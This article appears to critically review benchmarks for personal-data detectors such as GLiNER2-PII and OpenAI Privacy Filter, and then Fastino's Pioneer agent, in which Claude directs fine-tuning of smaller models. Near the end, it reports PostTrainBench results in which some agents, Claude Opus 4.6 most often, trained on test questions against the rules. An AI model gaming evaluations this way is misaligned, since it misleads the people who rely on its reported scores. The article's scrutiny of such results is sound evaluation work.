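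The new method may have its own limit of 192 items at a time, judging by the output format of SecuPi's copy. If so, it would miss more than a third of the email addresses in a customer list of 300. Splitting the list into chunks would avoid this, and GLiNER2.5's software can do so with overlapping chunks. Fastino's example uses chunks of 384 words with an overlap of 64. The software keeps an item only if its start and end fall in the same chunk, which a 64-word overlap guarantees for practically any name or address.

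Nested spans should still work in GLiNER2.5. It removes overlapping results by default, but according to SecuPi it does this separately for each label, so a last name inside a full name would be kept. Spans must still start and end at word boundaries, so an access token inside a web address is no easier to find than before.

None of this changes GLiNER2-PII, which Fastino built on the older architecture and which still has the twelve-word limit.

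## How accurate GLiNER2-PII is against other detectors

GLiNER2-PII beat four other detectors in Fastino's own test, with an average F1 of 0.471 against 0.391 for the runner-up. But the test texts are synthetic, and their labels follow a rule that few companies would use for masking. In later tests by other people, GLiNER2-PII usually did better than OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but it lost to several detectors that Fastino hadn't included.

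### The SPY test

Zaratiana and colleagues ran the five detectors on 200 texts from a public dataset called SPY, half of them legal questions and half medical consultations. The dataset has seven types of personal data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, ID numbers, web addresses and usernames. A span counts as correct only if its type, first character and last character all match the label.

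| Detector | Average F1 | Legal F1 | Medical F1 | Legal recall | Medical recall | Legal precision | Medical precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2-PII | 0.471 | 0.475 | 0.467 | 0.722 | 0.681 | 0.354 | 0.355 |
| NVIDIA | 0.391 | 0.401 | 0.381 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.374 | 0.341 |
| urchade | 0.384 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.314 | 0.522 | 0.483 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.373 | 0.360 | 0.386 | 0.640 | 0.671 | 0.250 | 0.271 |
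| Knowledgator | 0.368 | 0.385 | 0.350 | 0.372 | 0.319 | 0.398 | 0.389 |

For every 100 labelled items in the legal texts, GLiNER2-PII finds about 72. It flags about 204 spans in total (72.2 / 0.354), so about 132 are wrong by this measure. Privacy Filter finds 64 and flags 256, so 192 are wrong. The urchade detector flags the fewest spans, 59, of which 31 are correct.

Only GLiNER2-PII and Privacy Filter find more than half of the items. Their higher recall counts for more in F2, a variant of F1 that treats recall as twice as important as precision, and Privacy Filter rises from fourth place by F1 to second. The average F2 scores over the two domains are 0.59 for GLiNER2-PII, 0.50 for Privacy Filter, 0.41 for NVIDIA, 0.35 for Knowledgator and 0.34 for urchade.

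Recall deserves the extra weight in masking because nobody can take back a password once it has reached another company's server. Misses also add up within a document. A legal text in SPY has about 6.5 labelled items on average, so if GLiNER2-PII had an independent 72% chance of finding each one, it would find every item in only about 12% of the texts.

That estimate is too pessimistic, because exact matching counts some harmless errors as misses. If a detector splits the name "Nuria Batista" into two names, "Nuria" and "Batista", it gets one miss and two false alarms, although masking both hides the whole name. A detector that labels a username as an email address also gets a miss, but masking still hides the username. A detector that marks only "Nuria" gets a miss too, and that error leaves the surname visible. The share of personal-data characters that a tool hides, whatever type it gives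 them, would be a better measure for masking, but Fastino hasn't published it.

### Synthetic texts and an unusual rule

Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025), in *SPY*, call their dataset "entirely synthetic". Meta's Llama-3-70B wrote each text in the style of a legal question on Reddit or a patient's form, using an invented occupation and personality. It then added placeholders for the writer's personal details, and a program called Faker supplied made-up names, numbers and addresses. Zaratiana and colleagues mistakenly describe these texts as "naturally occurring" and take the results as a sign that GLiNER2-PII will work on real documents.

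The test therefore shows that a detector trained on one language model's invented documents also works on another's, but it gives little evidence of how well the detector would work on scanned letters or badly typed emails. Savkin and colleagues had no suitable data to check how well their own method carries over to real text, and they advise using the dataset only for research.

SPY's labelling rule probably affects the scores more. Only details about the writer count as personal data, so the names, phone numbers and addresses of other people, which Llama added in the last step of generation, have no labels. One text, written as a marketing coordinator named Nuria Batista, mentions an attorney named Emily Brown and Brown's office address. If a detector masks Brown's details, they count as false positives.

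Results for Presidio, Microsoft's free toolkit of patterns and entity recognisers, suggest how much this lowers precision. In Savkin and colleagues' own tests, Presidio found 92% of the writers' email addresses in the legal texts, with a precision of 34%. Software rarely mistakes other text for an email address because the format is so distinctive, so most of the false alarms were probably other people's real addresses. GLiNER2-PII's overall precision is about the same, at 35%, so many of its 132 "wrong" flags are probably personal details that most companies would want to hide.

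Zaratiana and colleagues don't mention this rule when they discuss precision. They attribute the false alarms to the model mistaking common nouns, organisations and products for people's names. Both causes may well contribute, but we would need to count the false alarms by type to know how much each does.

Detectors trained or prompted to follow the rule score far higher. Savkin and colleagues trained a DeBERTa encoder on one domain and tested it on the other, and its F1 was between 88 and 98 out of 100 for every type. With no training, Llama-3-70B scored between 63 and 93 when prompted to find only the author's details, though it had an advantage because it had also generated the texts. Fastino could have stated the rule in GLiNER2-PII's label descriptions, with wording such as "the writer's own phone number", but it doesn't report trying this.

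### How firm the lead is

Fastino tested on 200 of SPY's 8,688 texts and did not explain how it chose them or report error bars. Going by the dataset's averages, the sample has about 1,350 labelled items, so GLiNER2-PII's lead of 0.08 in F1 is unlikely to be luck. The four rivals are within 0.023 of each other, so their order means little. On medical texts, GLiNER2-PII and Privacy Filter differ in recall by about 7 items in 700.

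Fastino's model card gives a second set of scores for the same benchmark, without the Knowledgator detector. GLiNER2-PII averages 0.477, NVIDIA 0.400, urchade 0.398 and Privacy Filter 0.380. These models always produce the same output for the same text and settings, so Fastino must have changed the texts, the settings or the scoring between the two runs. In the model card's scores, Privacy Filter has higher medical recall than GLiNER2-PII, 0.692 against 0.686. In the launch post, Newhauser and Zaratiana claim that GLiNER2-PII has the highest recall of any model tested in both domains, which is true in only one of Fastino's two sets of results.

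The conversion between label lists is a bigger source of doubt. Each detector has its own types, and Fastino had to map them to SPY's seven. Its paper doesn't give the mapping, which could matter in several ways:

- Privacy Filter puts usernames in the same category as people's names, while SPY has a separate type for them. Usernames are about 14% of SPY's items. If Fastino mapped the whole category to names, every username that the filter found would count as both a miss and a false alarm.
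- GLiNER2-PII has no type for web addresses, which are about 15% of SPY's items. Fastino either added a label for them or accepted that the model would miss them all.
- GLiNER2-PII can return a full name and the first name inside it. If both map to SPY's name type, the first name becomes a false alarm.

The username problem alone could account for Privacy Filter's lower recall on legal texts. If all usernames counted as misses, its recall on everything else would be about 0.74, slightly above GLiNER2-PII's 0.72. Correcting for the web-address problem could raise GLiNER2-PII's figure in the same way.

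The results also depend on each detector's threshold. NVIDIA uses a threshold of 0.3 in its own evaluation, and Privacy Filter has settings that trade precision for recall. Fastino's paper doesn't state which threshold it used for each detector. A lower threshold might have greatly improved the conservative urchade detector's recall while somewhat reducing its precision.

An outside test of Privacy Filter on the same dataset gave quite different numbers. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, used up to 2,000 SPY texts per domain:

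| Tester | Scoring | Precision (legal / medical) | Recall (legal / medical) | F1 (legal / medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastino | Exact span and type | 0.250 / 0.271 | 0.640 / 0.671 | 0.360 / 0.386 |
| Uppala | Exact span | 0.314 / 0.324 | 0.814 / 0.818 | 0.453 / 0.464 |

Privacy Filter's F1 scores in Uppala's test almost equal GLiNER2-PII's in Fastino's, and its recall is much higher. Uppala didn't test GLiNER2-PII, and describes a matching rule based on position alone, which would raise the scores if types didn't have to match. In the same test, a general-purpose GLiNER model from 2024 scored about 0.50, and GPT-4o scored 0.587 on legal texts and 0.702 on medical ones. Changing the sample and the scoring changed Privacy Filter's score by about 0.09, more than GLiNER2-PII's lead over NVIDIA's detector. That lead may still be real, but confirming it would require testing all the detectors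 under one published mapping.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to mask text before it goes into logs, search indexes or training data, and uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI first trained a small text generator similar in design to its gpt-oss models, then replaced the output layer with one that tags tokens. It also changed the attention mechanism so that each token can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it.

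Privacy Filter has eight layers, each with 128 small networks called experts, but only four experts per layer process any given token. It therefore uses only about 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters per token. After the network scores the possible tags, the Viterbi algorithm looks for the best valid sequence of tags for the whole text. This prevents errors such as marking the end of a phone number without marking its start. The model accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, so most long documents don't need to be split.

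Its eight categories are people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers (including payment cards) and secrets (including passwords and API keys). The first six cover only private items, so a company's public phone number should stay visible.

OpenAI reports that its filter has an F1 of 96.0% by token and 92.6% by exact span on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual dataset. The gap is much wider on CredData, a collection of program code with leaked credentials, where de Bourcy and colleagues report 84.2% by token and 61.7% by exact span. The filter often finds a password there but marks the wrong start or end.

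OpenAI also gives a corrected token score of 97.4% on PII-Masking-300k. GPT-5.4 reviewed the items that the filter had flagged but the dataset hadn't labelled, and OpenAI stopped counting about 10,000 of them as errors. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. But like Fastino's analysis of GLiGuard's mistakes, this review covered only errors, so it could only raise the score.

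Fastino left PII-Masking-300k out of its comparison because several public detectors had trained on it. That is a fair reason, but OpenAI says it did not train Privacy Filter on that dataset, and leaving it out removed the benchmark on which Privacy Filter looks best.

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity and can miss uncommon names and new kinds of credentials. The filter also depends heavily on nearby clues. In a test with invented English sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% without one. A column of bare phone numbers in a spreadsheet would therefore be a hard case for it. Even with a clue in front, it found only 41% of addresses.

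Fine-tuning on 1% of SPY's training texts raised the filter's token F1 on that dataset from 0.545 to 0.879, and 10% raised it to 0.962. Some of this gain must come from learning that only the writer's details count. A company with a few hundred labelled documents may therefore care less about which detector scores better before fine-tuning.

### Whether the rivals are larger

Privacy Filter is the only one of the four rivals that is clearly much larger than GLiNER2-PII, though it uses fewer parameters per token. NVIDIA says its detector has 570 million parameters, but Hsu and Berlin of Cisco counted 445 million in the released files (*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, 2026). By these figures, it is one and a half to two times the size of GLiNER2-PII. The urchade detector is probably about the same size as GLiNER2-PII, since flowxai's *cee-pii*, a fine-tuned copy of urchade's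 multilingual GLiNER, has about 300 million parameters. The "base" in the Knowledgator model's name suggests that it is small too.

So the David-and-Goliath story that Fastino tells about GLiGuard doesn't apply here. GLiNER2-PII does have a speed advantage, at least on the workstation GPU that Hsu and Berlin used:

| Detector | Parameters | Peak GPU memory | Median time per text | Texts per second (batches of 8) |
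|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2-PII | 307 million | 5.8 GiB | 27 ms | 30.8 |
| NVIDIA | 445 million | 11.0 GiB | 77 ms | 13.4 |
| Privacy Filter | 1.4 billion, 50 million active | 6.3 GiB | 174 ms | 6.1 |

Privacy Filter is the slowest despite its few active parameters. The times cover the whole process, including decoding the spans, so the network itself may not be the bottleneck. At 31 texts per second, GLiNER2-PII could process all of SPY in under five minutes, so computing time can't explain why Fastino stopped at 200 texts.

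### Later tests by other developers

Hsu and Berlin published their comparison in October 2026 to present their own 141-million-parameter detector. It covers 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as card and passport numbers. It leaves out street addresses, as well as names, which GLiNER2-PII tends to over-predict.

They adjusted each detector's threshold for each type so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations, and then measured recall. This is closer to what a company with heavy traffic needs than F1 at a fixed threshold. On AI4Privacy, a synthetic multilingual dataset that GPT-5 Mini had relabelled for them, the results for the types that GLiNER2-PII shares with either rival were:

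| Type | GLiNER2-PII | NVIDIA | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 98.2% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 93.5% | 80.8% | 94.8% |
| Credit card number | 56.8% | 68.5% | not compared |
| Tax number | 39.5% | 63.7% | not compared |

NVIDIA's detector also beat GLiNER2-PII on all six types they shared in the Nemotron PII dataset, but NVIDIA trained it on that dataset. On the same dataset, GLiNER2-PII beat Privacy Filter on both phone numbers and email addresses. The Cisco detector had the highest recall in 11 of its 14 comparisons when scored against the new labels, which its developers wrote, and in 9 of 14 when scored against the datasets' original labels.

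GLiNER2-PII found 72% of the driving licence numbers in AI4Privacy when its output was scored against the new labels, but only 19% when the same output was scored against the original ones. Many of the original labels mark numbers that nobody could identify from the text, such as the one in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the dataset calls a passport number.

GLiNER2-PII did best when Hsu and Berlin scored exact spans with thresholds chosen on a validation sample. Its F1 was 0.851 on AI4Privacy and 0.934 on Nemotron PII, about twice its score on SPY. It beat the Cisco detector on AI4Privacy. Neither NVIDIA's model nor OpenAI's beat the Cisco detector on either dataset. Much of the difference from SPY is probably because AI4Privacy and Nemotron PII have easier types of data and labels that don't depend on whose data it is.

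Innovius, which makes a competing detector called ShinrAI, published a broader comparison in September 2026. It counts a find as correct if it touches the right text with the right type, and it runs each competitor at its best threshold. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for English test sets on which it ran both GLiNER2-PII and Privacy Filter:

| Test set | GLiNER2-PII | Privacy Filter | Presidio | Liquid AI's LFM2.5 PII |
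|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gretel (synthetic paperwork) | 54.6 | 34.0 | 44.2 | 84.5 |
| Nemotron PII (synthetic paperwork) | 49.7 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 87.3 |
| TAB (court rulings) | 53.0 | 36.1 | 72.8 | 60.0 |
| Chat-attack prompts | 74.3 | 55.0 | 75.6 | not tested |

GLiNER2-PII scores higher than Privacy Filter on three of these four sets and lower on the fourth. On another set, which covers six languages, GLiNER2-PII scores higher in German, French and Portuguese, while Privacy Filter scores higher in English, Spanish and Italian. GLiNER2-PII scores higher than the urchade detector in every comparison.

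Innovius's results count against Fastino's claim that GLiNER2-PII is "the most accurate PII model available". Liquid AI's detector scores far higher than GLiNER2-PII on both sets of paperwork. Presidio, which is years older and which Fastino didn't test, beats GLiNER2-PII on three of the four sets. Innovius has an interest in making competitors look weak, but it has much less reason to favor Presidio over GLiNER2-PII. It also reports that its own detector loses to Liquid AI's on both sets of paperwork.

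A more favorable result for Fastino came from another competitor, the Lisbon startup Opami, in December 2026. Its benchmark has 1,558 documents in 39 languages, containing 36,595 personal details. Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*, reports that Opami's model hid 91.7% of these details in full. GLiNER2-PII came closest, with 68.1%, while Google Cloud DLP hid 40.5%, Privacy Filter 36.1% and Presidio 31.4%. Opami's founder, Greg Stoos, built the model and the benchmark and ran every test himself, though he has since published the data and the raw outputs.

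Opami ran each tool with every label it offers, so a detector with 42 labels had an advantage over one with eight. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to hide as much as possible. But the percentages measure only what a tool hides, with no penalty for masking harmless words, so they are consistent with Presidio's good F1 scores in Innovius's tests.

Privacy Filter's recall was 61 points higher in a June 2026 test than the 36.1% it scored on Opami's December benchmark. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) reported the June test and presented Rampart, a 14.7 MB filter from the US government's National Design Studio that runs in a web browser. On 30,000 texts from the OpenPII dataset, Rampart found 98.4% of the private terms, Privacy Filter 97.4% and a small general-purpose GLiNER 94.2%. Groot and Coristine didn't test GLiNER2-PII, and they had trained Rampart on other texts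 from OpenPII, so its narrow lead proves little. But they hadn't trained Privacy Filter, and it still did far better than on Opami's benchmark. A buyer who saw only one of the two tests could badly misjudge how much personal data Privacy Filter misses.

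## How the Pioneer agent builds and repairs a model

The Pioneer agent writes training texts, as it did for GLiNER2-PII, but it also decides what to try after each training run and can repair models that are already in use. In Fastino's tests, every model Pioneer worked on scored higher afterward. But much of the improvement came from teaching untuned models how to format an answer, and Fastino measured Pioneer's best-known repair result on messages that the agent had also used for training.

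### The parts of the system

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large language model, directs the work from a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run shell commands, search the web and edit files. In each turn, Claude reasons about the results so far and uses a tool, for example to download a dataset or start a training run. Atreja and colleagues allow up to 1,500 turns to build a new model and up to 500 to repair an existing one.

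Claude trains much smaller models: GLiNER2 and, for tasks that involve writing, the decoders Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2-3B. A GLiNER2 training run takes 2 to 5 minutes and a decoder run takes 10 to 30. Pioneer always trains decoders with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, but GLiNER2 is small enough to retrain in full.

A run of several hundred turns can produce more text than fits in Claude's context window. Claude therefore passes data-heavy jobs to sub-agents, which save their results to disk and return only a summary. Claude also keeps a log of dataset versions and test scores that it can reread. A component called the Context Manager condenses the older parts of the conversation while keeping the key decisions. Fastino calls this component proprietary and doesn't explain how it works, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the full system or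 find out how much the results depend on the Context Manager.

### Building a model from a description

A user's request can be as short as "fine-tune Llama 3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge" (ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions). Claude identifies the type of task and searches the web for data and for published scores to aim at. If there is no public dataset, a larger "teacher" model writes examples.

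Before training, the agent sets aside a validation set that includes ordinary examples, examples where the right answer is to flag nothing, and borderline cases. It then trains at least two versions of the model in parallel, scores them on the validation set, studies the mistakes and tries again. It normally stops once the score passes 0.96, but Claude can lower this target if the remaining mistakes look impossible to fix. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it attributed 89% of the failures to facts missing from Llama 3.2-3B, and stopped at 48.6%.

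Fastino Labs sells this as Research Mode. It also offers Agent Mode, in which the user directs the work in a chat and can have a trained model in as little as 10 minutes.

### Repairing a deployed model

A repair starts with a log of a deployed model's inputs and outputs. Someone, or some program, has already marked each output right or wrong and supplied the correct answer where needed. The agent then works through these steps:

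1. It groups the failures by cause and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as failures due to a badly written prompt.
2. It checks each suspected weakness on the live model. If long messages seem to cause trouble, it lengthens messages that the model handled correctly until the answers go wrong.
3. It builds a training set around the confirmed weaknesses.
4. It trains a new model and tests it on the old failures and on a sample of old successes.

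Training always restarts from the original base model, not from the deployed version. The model's behaviour then depends only on the current dataset, so the agent can undo a bad change by going back to an earlier dataset.

### How the search works

Atreja and colleagues call one complete training attempt a pipeline, π = (D, H, S). D is the dataset, H is the settings, such as the base model and the learning rate, and S is the learning strategy, such as whether the training examples include written reasoning. The agent looks for the pipeline with the highest validation score f(π), subject to

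r(π) ≤ 2

where r counts regressions, meaning examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. This limit applies only to repairs, since a newly built model has no predecessor.

In its full form, the search is a Monte Carlo graph search. It records every attempt and links it to the attempt that it modified. To decide which attempt to build on next, it gives each candidate a priority:

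priority = average score of the attempts that grew out of it + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of attempts and n is the number of visits to this candidate. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches that the agent has hardly tried. Suppose that after 10 attempts, branch A averages 0.70 over six visits and branch B averages 0.65 over two. With c = 0.2, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.86, so the agent explores B. With c = 0.1, A scores slightly higher. Pioneer lowers c as the search goes on, to shift from exploring to refining. If a branch stops improving, the agent can make a more drastic change or combine the best ideas from several branches.

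The formula has less influence than this description suggests. Atreja and colleagues give no schedule for c because Claude adjusts it by judgement, so two runs could make different choices from the same scores. They used the full graph search in only one of their eight building tests. In the other seven, the agent changed something, tested it and kept what worked.

A second set of rules tells the agent what kind of change to make:

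| Validation score | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Rebuild the dataset |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Keep the dataset and tune the settings |
| Above 0.95 | Add two or three examples for each remaining type of failure |
| Lower than the previous attempt | Return to the previous dataset and settings |

Claude doesn't always follow these rules, and ignoring them helped on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3.2-3B was scoring between 30% and 40%, a range for which the rules prescribe a new dataset. The agent instead cut the number of passes through the data from five to two and used batches of 16. The score rose to 43.7%, the agent's best result on that task.

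### The ARC-Challenge run

The one full graph search, with Llama 3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, took 11 attempts. These were the main steps:

| Attempt | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Untuned model | 5.3% |
| 1 | Training on answers in the right format | 48.1% |
| 2 | More data | 61.3% |
| 3 | Reasoning written by GPT-4.1 | 68.6% |
| 5 | Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% |
| 6 | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning plus "validation data" | 72.6% |
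| 7–11 | More data, larger LoRA weights or a lower learning rate | 68.7–72.4% |

Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. The untuned model scored 5.3% because it mostly wrote new questions instead of answering. The first two attempts, which taught it to pick an option, account for 56 of the 67 points gained.

Written reasoning raised the score by only about 7 points over the best result without it. Atreja and colleagues attribute a 21-point gain to reasoning because they measure from the first attempt.

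The increase from 68.9% to 72.6% is hard to interpret because the Pioneer paper doesn't define the "validation data" that the agent added to the training data. The paper says the agent's own validation set is never used for training, so the phrase probably refers to ARC's official validation questions. In that case, the agent may have been scoring its attempts on ARC's test questions, and 72.6% would be the best of 11 scores on the same test.

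### What goes into a training set

Pioneer builds its training sets from up to three kinds of example:

- **Gold examples** (40–60%) pair an input with its correct output. In a repair, they are corrected versions of logged failures.
- **Hard negatives** (25–35%) look like another case but need a different answer. "Switch to Spanish" is a request to change the language setting, while "Say good morning in Spanish" is a request to translate.
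- **Replay examples** (10–20%) come from the deployed model's earlier training data and help the new model keep its old abilities. Pioneer needs them only when it repairs a model that someone has already fine-tuned. Otherwise it uses about 65% gold examples and 35% hard negatives.

Every gold example for a difficult case should have a matching hard negative. No label may have more than three times as many examples as another, and each label needs three to five differently worded patterns. Training texts should be about as long as real inputs. For writing tasks, a teacher model adds step-by-step reasoning to the examples.

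In practice, the agent doesn't follow these rules strictly either. To build a spam filter, it started from 4,458 text messages. These were apparently the entire training portion of a public collection in which harmless messages outnumber spam by almost seven to one.

The rules that Fastino gave the agent include training on written reasoning, using hard negatives, preferring small clean datasets and rolling back after a loss. A post on Pioneer's website lists these four among the methods that the agent worked out for itself, under the heading "The agent started discovering doctrine on its own". The agent did work out some details by experiment, such as training for one pass on news summaries and eight on dialogue summaries.

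### Results for models built from a description

Fastino tested the building mode on eight combinations of task and base model. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, XSum involves summarising news articles, and SAMSum involves summarising chats. The summary scores are ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. The spam score is F1, and the others are the percentage of correct answers. All scores here are out of 100.

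| Task | Base model | Untuned | After Pioneer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | GLiNER2 | 15.9 | 99.7 | 83.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.2-3B | 5.3 | 72.6 | 67.3 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2-3B | about 0 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2-3B | about 8 | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval | Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 92.7 | 21.4 |
| SAMSum | Qwen3-8B | 13.4 | 25.4 | 12.0 |
| XSum | Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
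| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 93.3 | 1.6 |

The gains therefore range from 1.6 to 83.8 points, as the paper's abstract states. The conclusion gives a range of 21 to 84, which leaves out the three smallest gains.

The Llama results look much less impressive next to better baselines. According to the model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3B version, the untuned 3B model scores 69.1% on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples in the prompt. Pioneer's twelve hours of work added only 3.5 points to that. Meta's own instruction-tuned 3B model scores 78.6% on ARC-Challenge and 77.7% on GSM8K. The prompts and possibly the test questions differ, but Atreja and colleagues' description of 43.7% on GSM8K as "competitive for 3B-scale models" is hard to defend.

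The agent's search also contributed little to the largest gain. GLiNER2 reached an F1 of 98.3 on spam in the first round of ordinary training on a public dataset. The agent then wrote 55 examples aimed at the five remaining mistakes and retested the model on the same messages, where it scored an F1 of 99.7, or about one mistake.

Style accounts for much of the improvement in the summaries. Training on XSum cut the average summary from 32.6 words to 21. The biggest improvement on SAMSum came from a more specific system prompt, which asked for one to three sentences in the third person. Fastino doesn't report the untuned model's score with that prompt.

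The HumanEval result is the most convincing of the eight. Qwen3-8B had already been through instruction tuning, and the agent trained it on 374 problems from a different benchmark. In a separate exploratory run, Qwen scored 100% after the agent trained it on 173 of its own correct solutions. Atreja and colleagues don't say which problems those solutions were for, and a model trained on the test problems could also score 100%.

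This is a known problem with such agents. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose agents an untuned model, one GPU and up to 10 hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark. Some agents trained on the test questions even though the rules forbade it. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, broke this rule most often, 12 times in 84 runs, including eight times on HumanEval. Fastino's paper describes no comparable audit. Even without cheating, the paper's scores are probably a little too high, because the agent chose its best attempts using the same validation sets on which the scores were calculated, much as Fastino chose GLiGuard's override rule.

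Rank and colleagues also warn that early gains over an untuned model are easy, because such models often give the right answer in the wrong format. In their tests, models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which directs Pioneer, averaged 16.4% when Sonnet ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The untuned models averaged 7.5% with almost no examples in their prompts and 18.1% with a few, so adding examples helped more than having Sonnet 4.6 train the models. The model developers' own instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%.

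Pioneer's rules and search may make Claude better at this work, but Atreja and colleagues didn't test Claude on the same tasks without the rules and search. They cite PostTrainBench but report no score on it. General-purpose agents have improved since. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official tuned version. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several newer systems built for this kind of work, including DataMaster, AutoTrainess and ANDES.

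Pioneer's repeated attempts seem to help. The first training run gained nothing on TriviaQA and less than a point on HumanEval, so nearly all the improvement on those tasks came later.

### Seven scenarios with noisy logs

To test repairs, Fastino created AdaptFT-Bench, a benchmark that imitates a deployed model's logs. It adds noise to questions from public datasets. Some noise is fixable, such as a typo that leaves the right answer unchanged. Other noise is "poisonous", so training on the example would teach the model something false. For instance, the benchmark might change "bought" to "didn't buy" in a maths problem but keep the original answer.

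Each scenario has three stages of about 500 log entries, and the share of poisonous entries rises from 15% to 25% and then to 40%. Pioneer filters out the poisonous entries, pairs noisy inputs with clean ones and gets up to two training attempts per stage. If neither helps, it keeps the previous model.

The competing method, naive retraining, trains once per stage on everything. About 30% of its noisy failures receive no correction, so the model learns from its own wrong answers. About half of the poisonous examples receive a wrong correction. Naive retraining also has to deploy each new model, even if the old one was better.

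| Scenario | Pioneer, clean data | Pioneer, best after noise | Naive, clean data | Naive, after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 81.2 | 71.6 | 64.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.2-3B | 27.8 | 34.8 | 19.8 | 14.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.2-3B | 74.2 | 78.4 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2-3B | 73.5 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 90.3 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| XSum, Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 43.1 | 10.9 | 6.5 |
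| SAMSum, Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 41.4 | 21.7 | 16.8 |

Atreja and colleagues write in their abstract that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points", and Pioneer's website repeats the claim, but it is wrong. The 43 points are the final difference between the two TriviaQA models, and 39.5 of them existed before either model had trained on any noise. From start to finish, naive retraining lost 0.9 points on TriviaQA and at most 6.9 in any scenario, and it gained 2.9 on ARC-Challenge.

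Pioneer gained between 1.3 and 7.0 points after the clean stage. Its scores could not fall, because the rollback rule keeps the old model whenever a new one is worse. The same rule would have prevented drops under naive retraining. On GSM8K with Qwen, naive retraining could have kept its clean-stage model, which scored 71.6, and finished 9.6 points behind Pioneer instead of 16.5.

Atreja and colleagues' only explanation for the large differences on clean data is a brief mention of better data curation in the GSM8K scenario. The TriviaQA score is especially odd. In the building test, the agent stopped at 48.6% because Llama 3.2-3B didn't know enough facts, but here the same base model scores 73.5% on questions that include typos and false premises. The researchers caution against comparing absolute scores across the two tests because the questions differ, but the added noise should make the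 questions harder.

A more controlled experiment on GSM8K gave every method the correct answers, even for poisoned questions:

| Training method | All 572 questions | Noisy questions | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |
| Clean data only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Naive retraining, 40% poison | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |

Avoiding the poisoned data raised the score by seven or eight points. But Pioneer's model beat one trained only on clean data by only one point, or about six questions, which could easily be chance. Atreja and colleagues suggest that training on fixable noise made Pioneer's model more robust, but it scored slightly lower than the clean-data model on noisy questions, which doesn't fit that explanation.

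### Two repairs of GLiNER2

Fastino also tested repairs on two logs without artificial noise. It calls these production-style deployments, but the inputs came from public benchmarks, not customers.

The first log contains 2,999 requests to a virtual assistant from CLINC150, a dataset for intent classification. GLiNER2 sorted them into 30 intents and got 84.9% right. The agent examined the 453 failures and found a few recurring confusions. For example, questions about flight status often begin with "how long", and GLiNER2 tended to label them as questions about the time.

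The agent built a training set of 1,254 examples from corrected failures and hard negatives. The retrained model got 450 of the 453 failures right, or 99.3%, and 197 of 198 requests that GLiNER2 had handled correctly. One of the three remaining errors came from the dataset, which mislabels "tell me about today weather" as a question about replacing a bank card. The agent then added 17 examples to fix the other two, but the score fell to 98.5%, so the agent returned to the earlier model.

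The claim that accuracy rose "from 84.9% to 99.3%" combines two different measurements. The 84.9% covers all 2,999 requests, while the 99.3% covers only the 453 failures, on which the original model scored zero by definition. If the results on the 198 successes are typical, the new model would get about 99.5% of the whole log right. But the training data included corrected versions of the failures, so neither figure measures how well the model handles new requests. Fastino Labs advertises 99.3% accuracy on intent classification as a match for much larger frontier models, but the paper reports no frontier model's score on this task.

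The second log has 3,020 texts from CoNLL-2003, a dataset of news stories with labelled names. GLiNER2 had an F1 of 0.345, with 11,367 false alarms and 1,890 misses, which works out to a precision of about 0.23 and a recall of about 0.65. GLiNER2-PII's precision is also lower than its recall on SPY, but the gap is smaller. Many of GLiNER2's false alarms were in texts that contained no names, and others came from giving one name several labels.

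The agent added many texts without names to the training data. When a platform fault kept its LoRA models from running, it switched to full training. It also moved to a larger version of GLiNER2 and raised the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. F1 rose to 0.810, and the number of texts with errors fell from 2,740 to 821.

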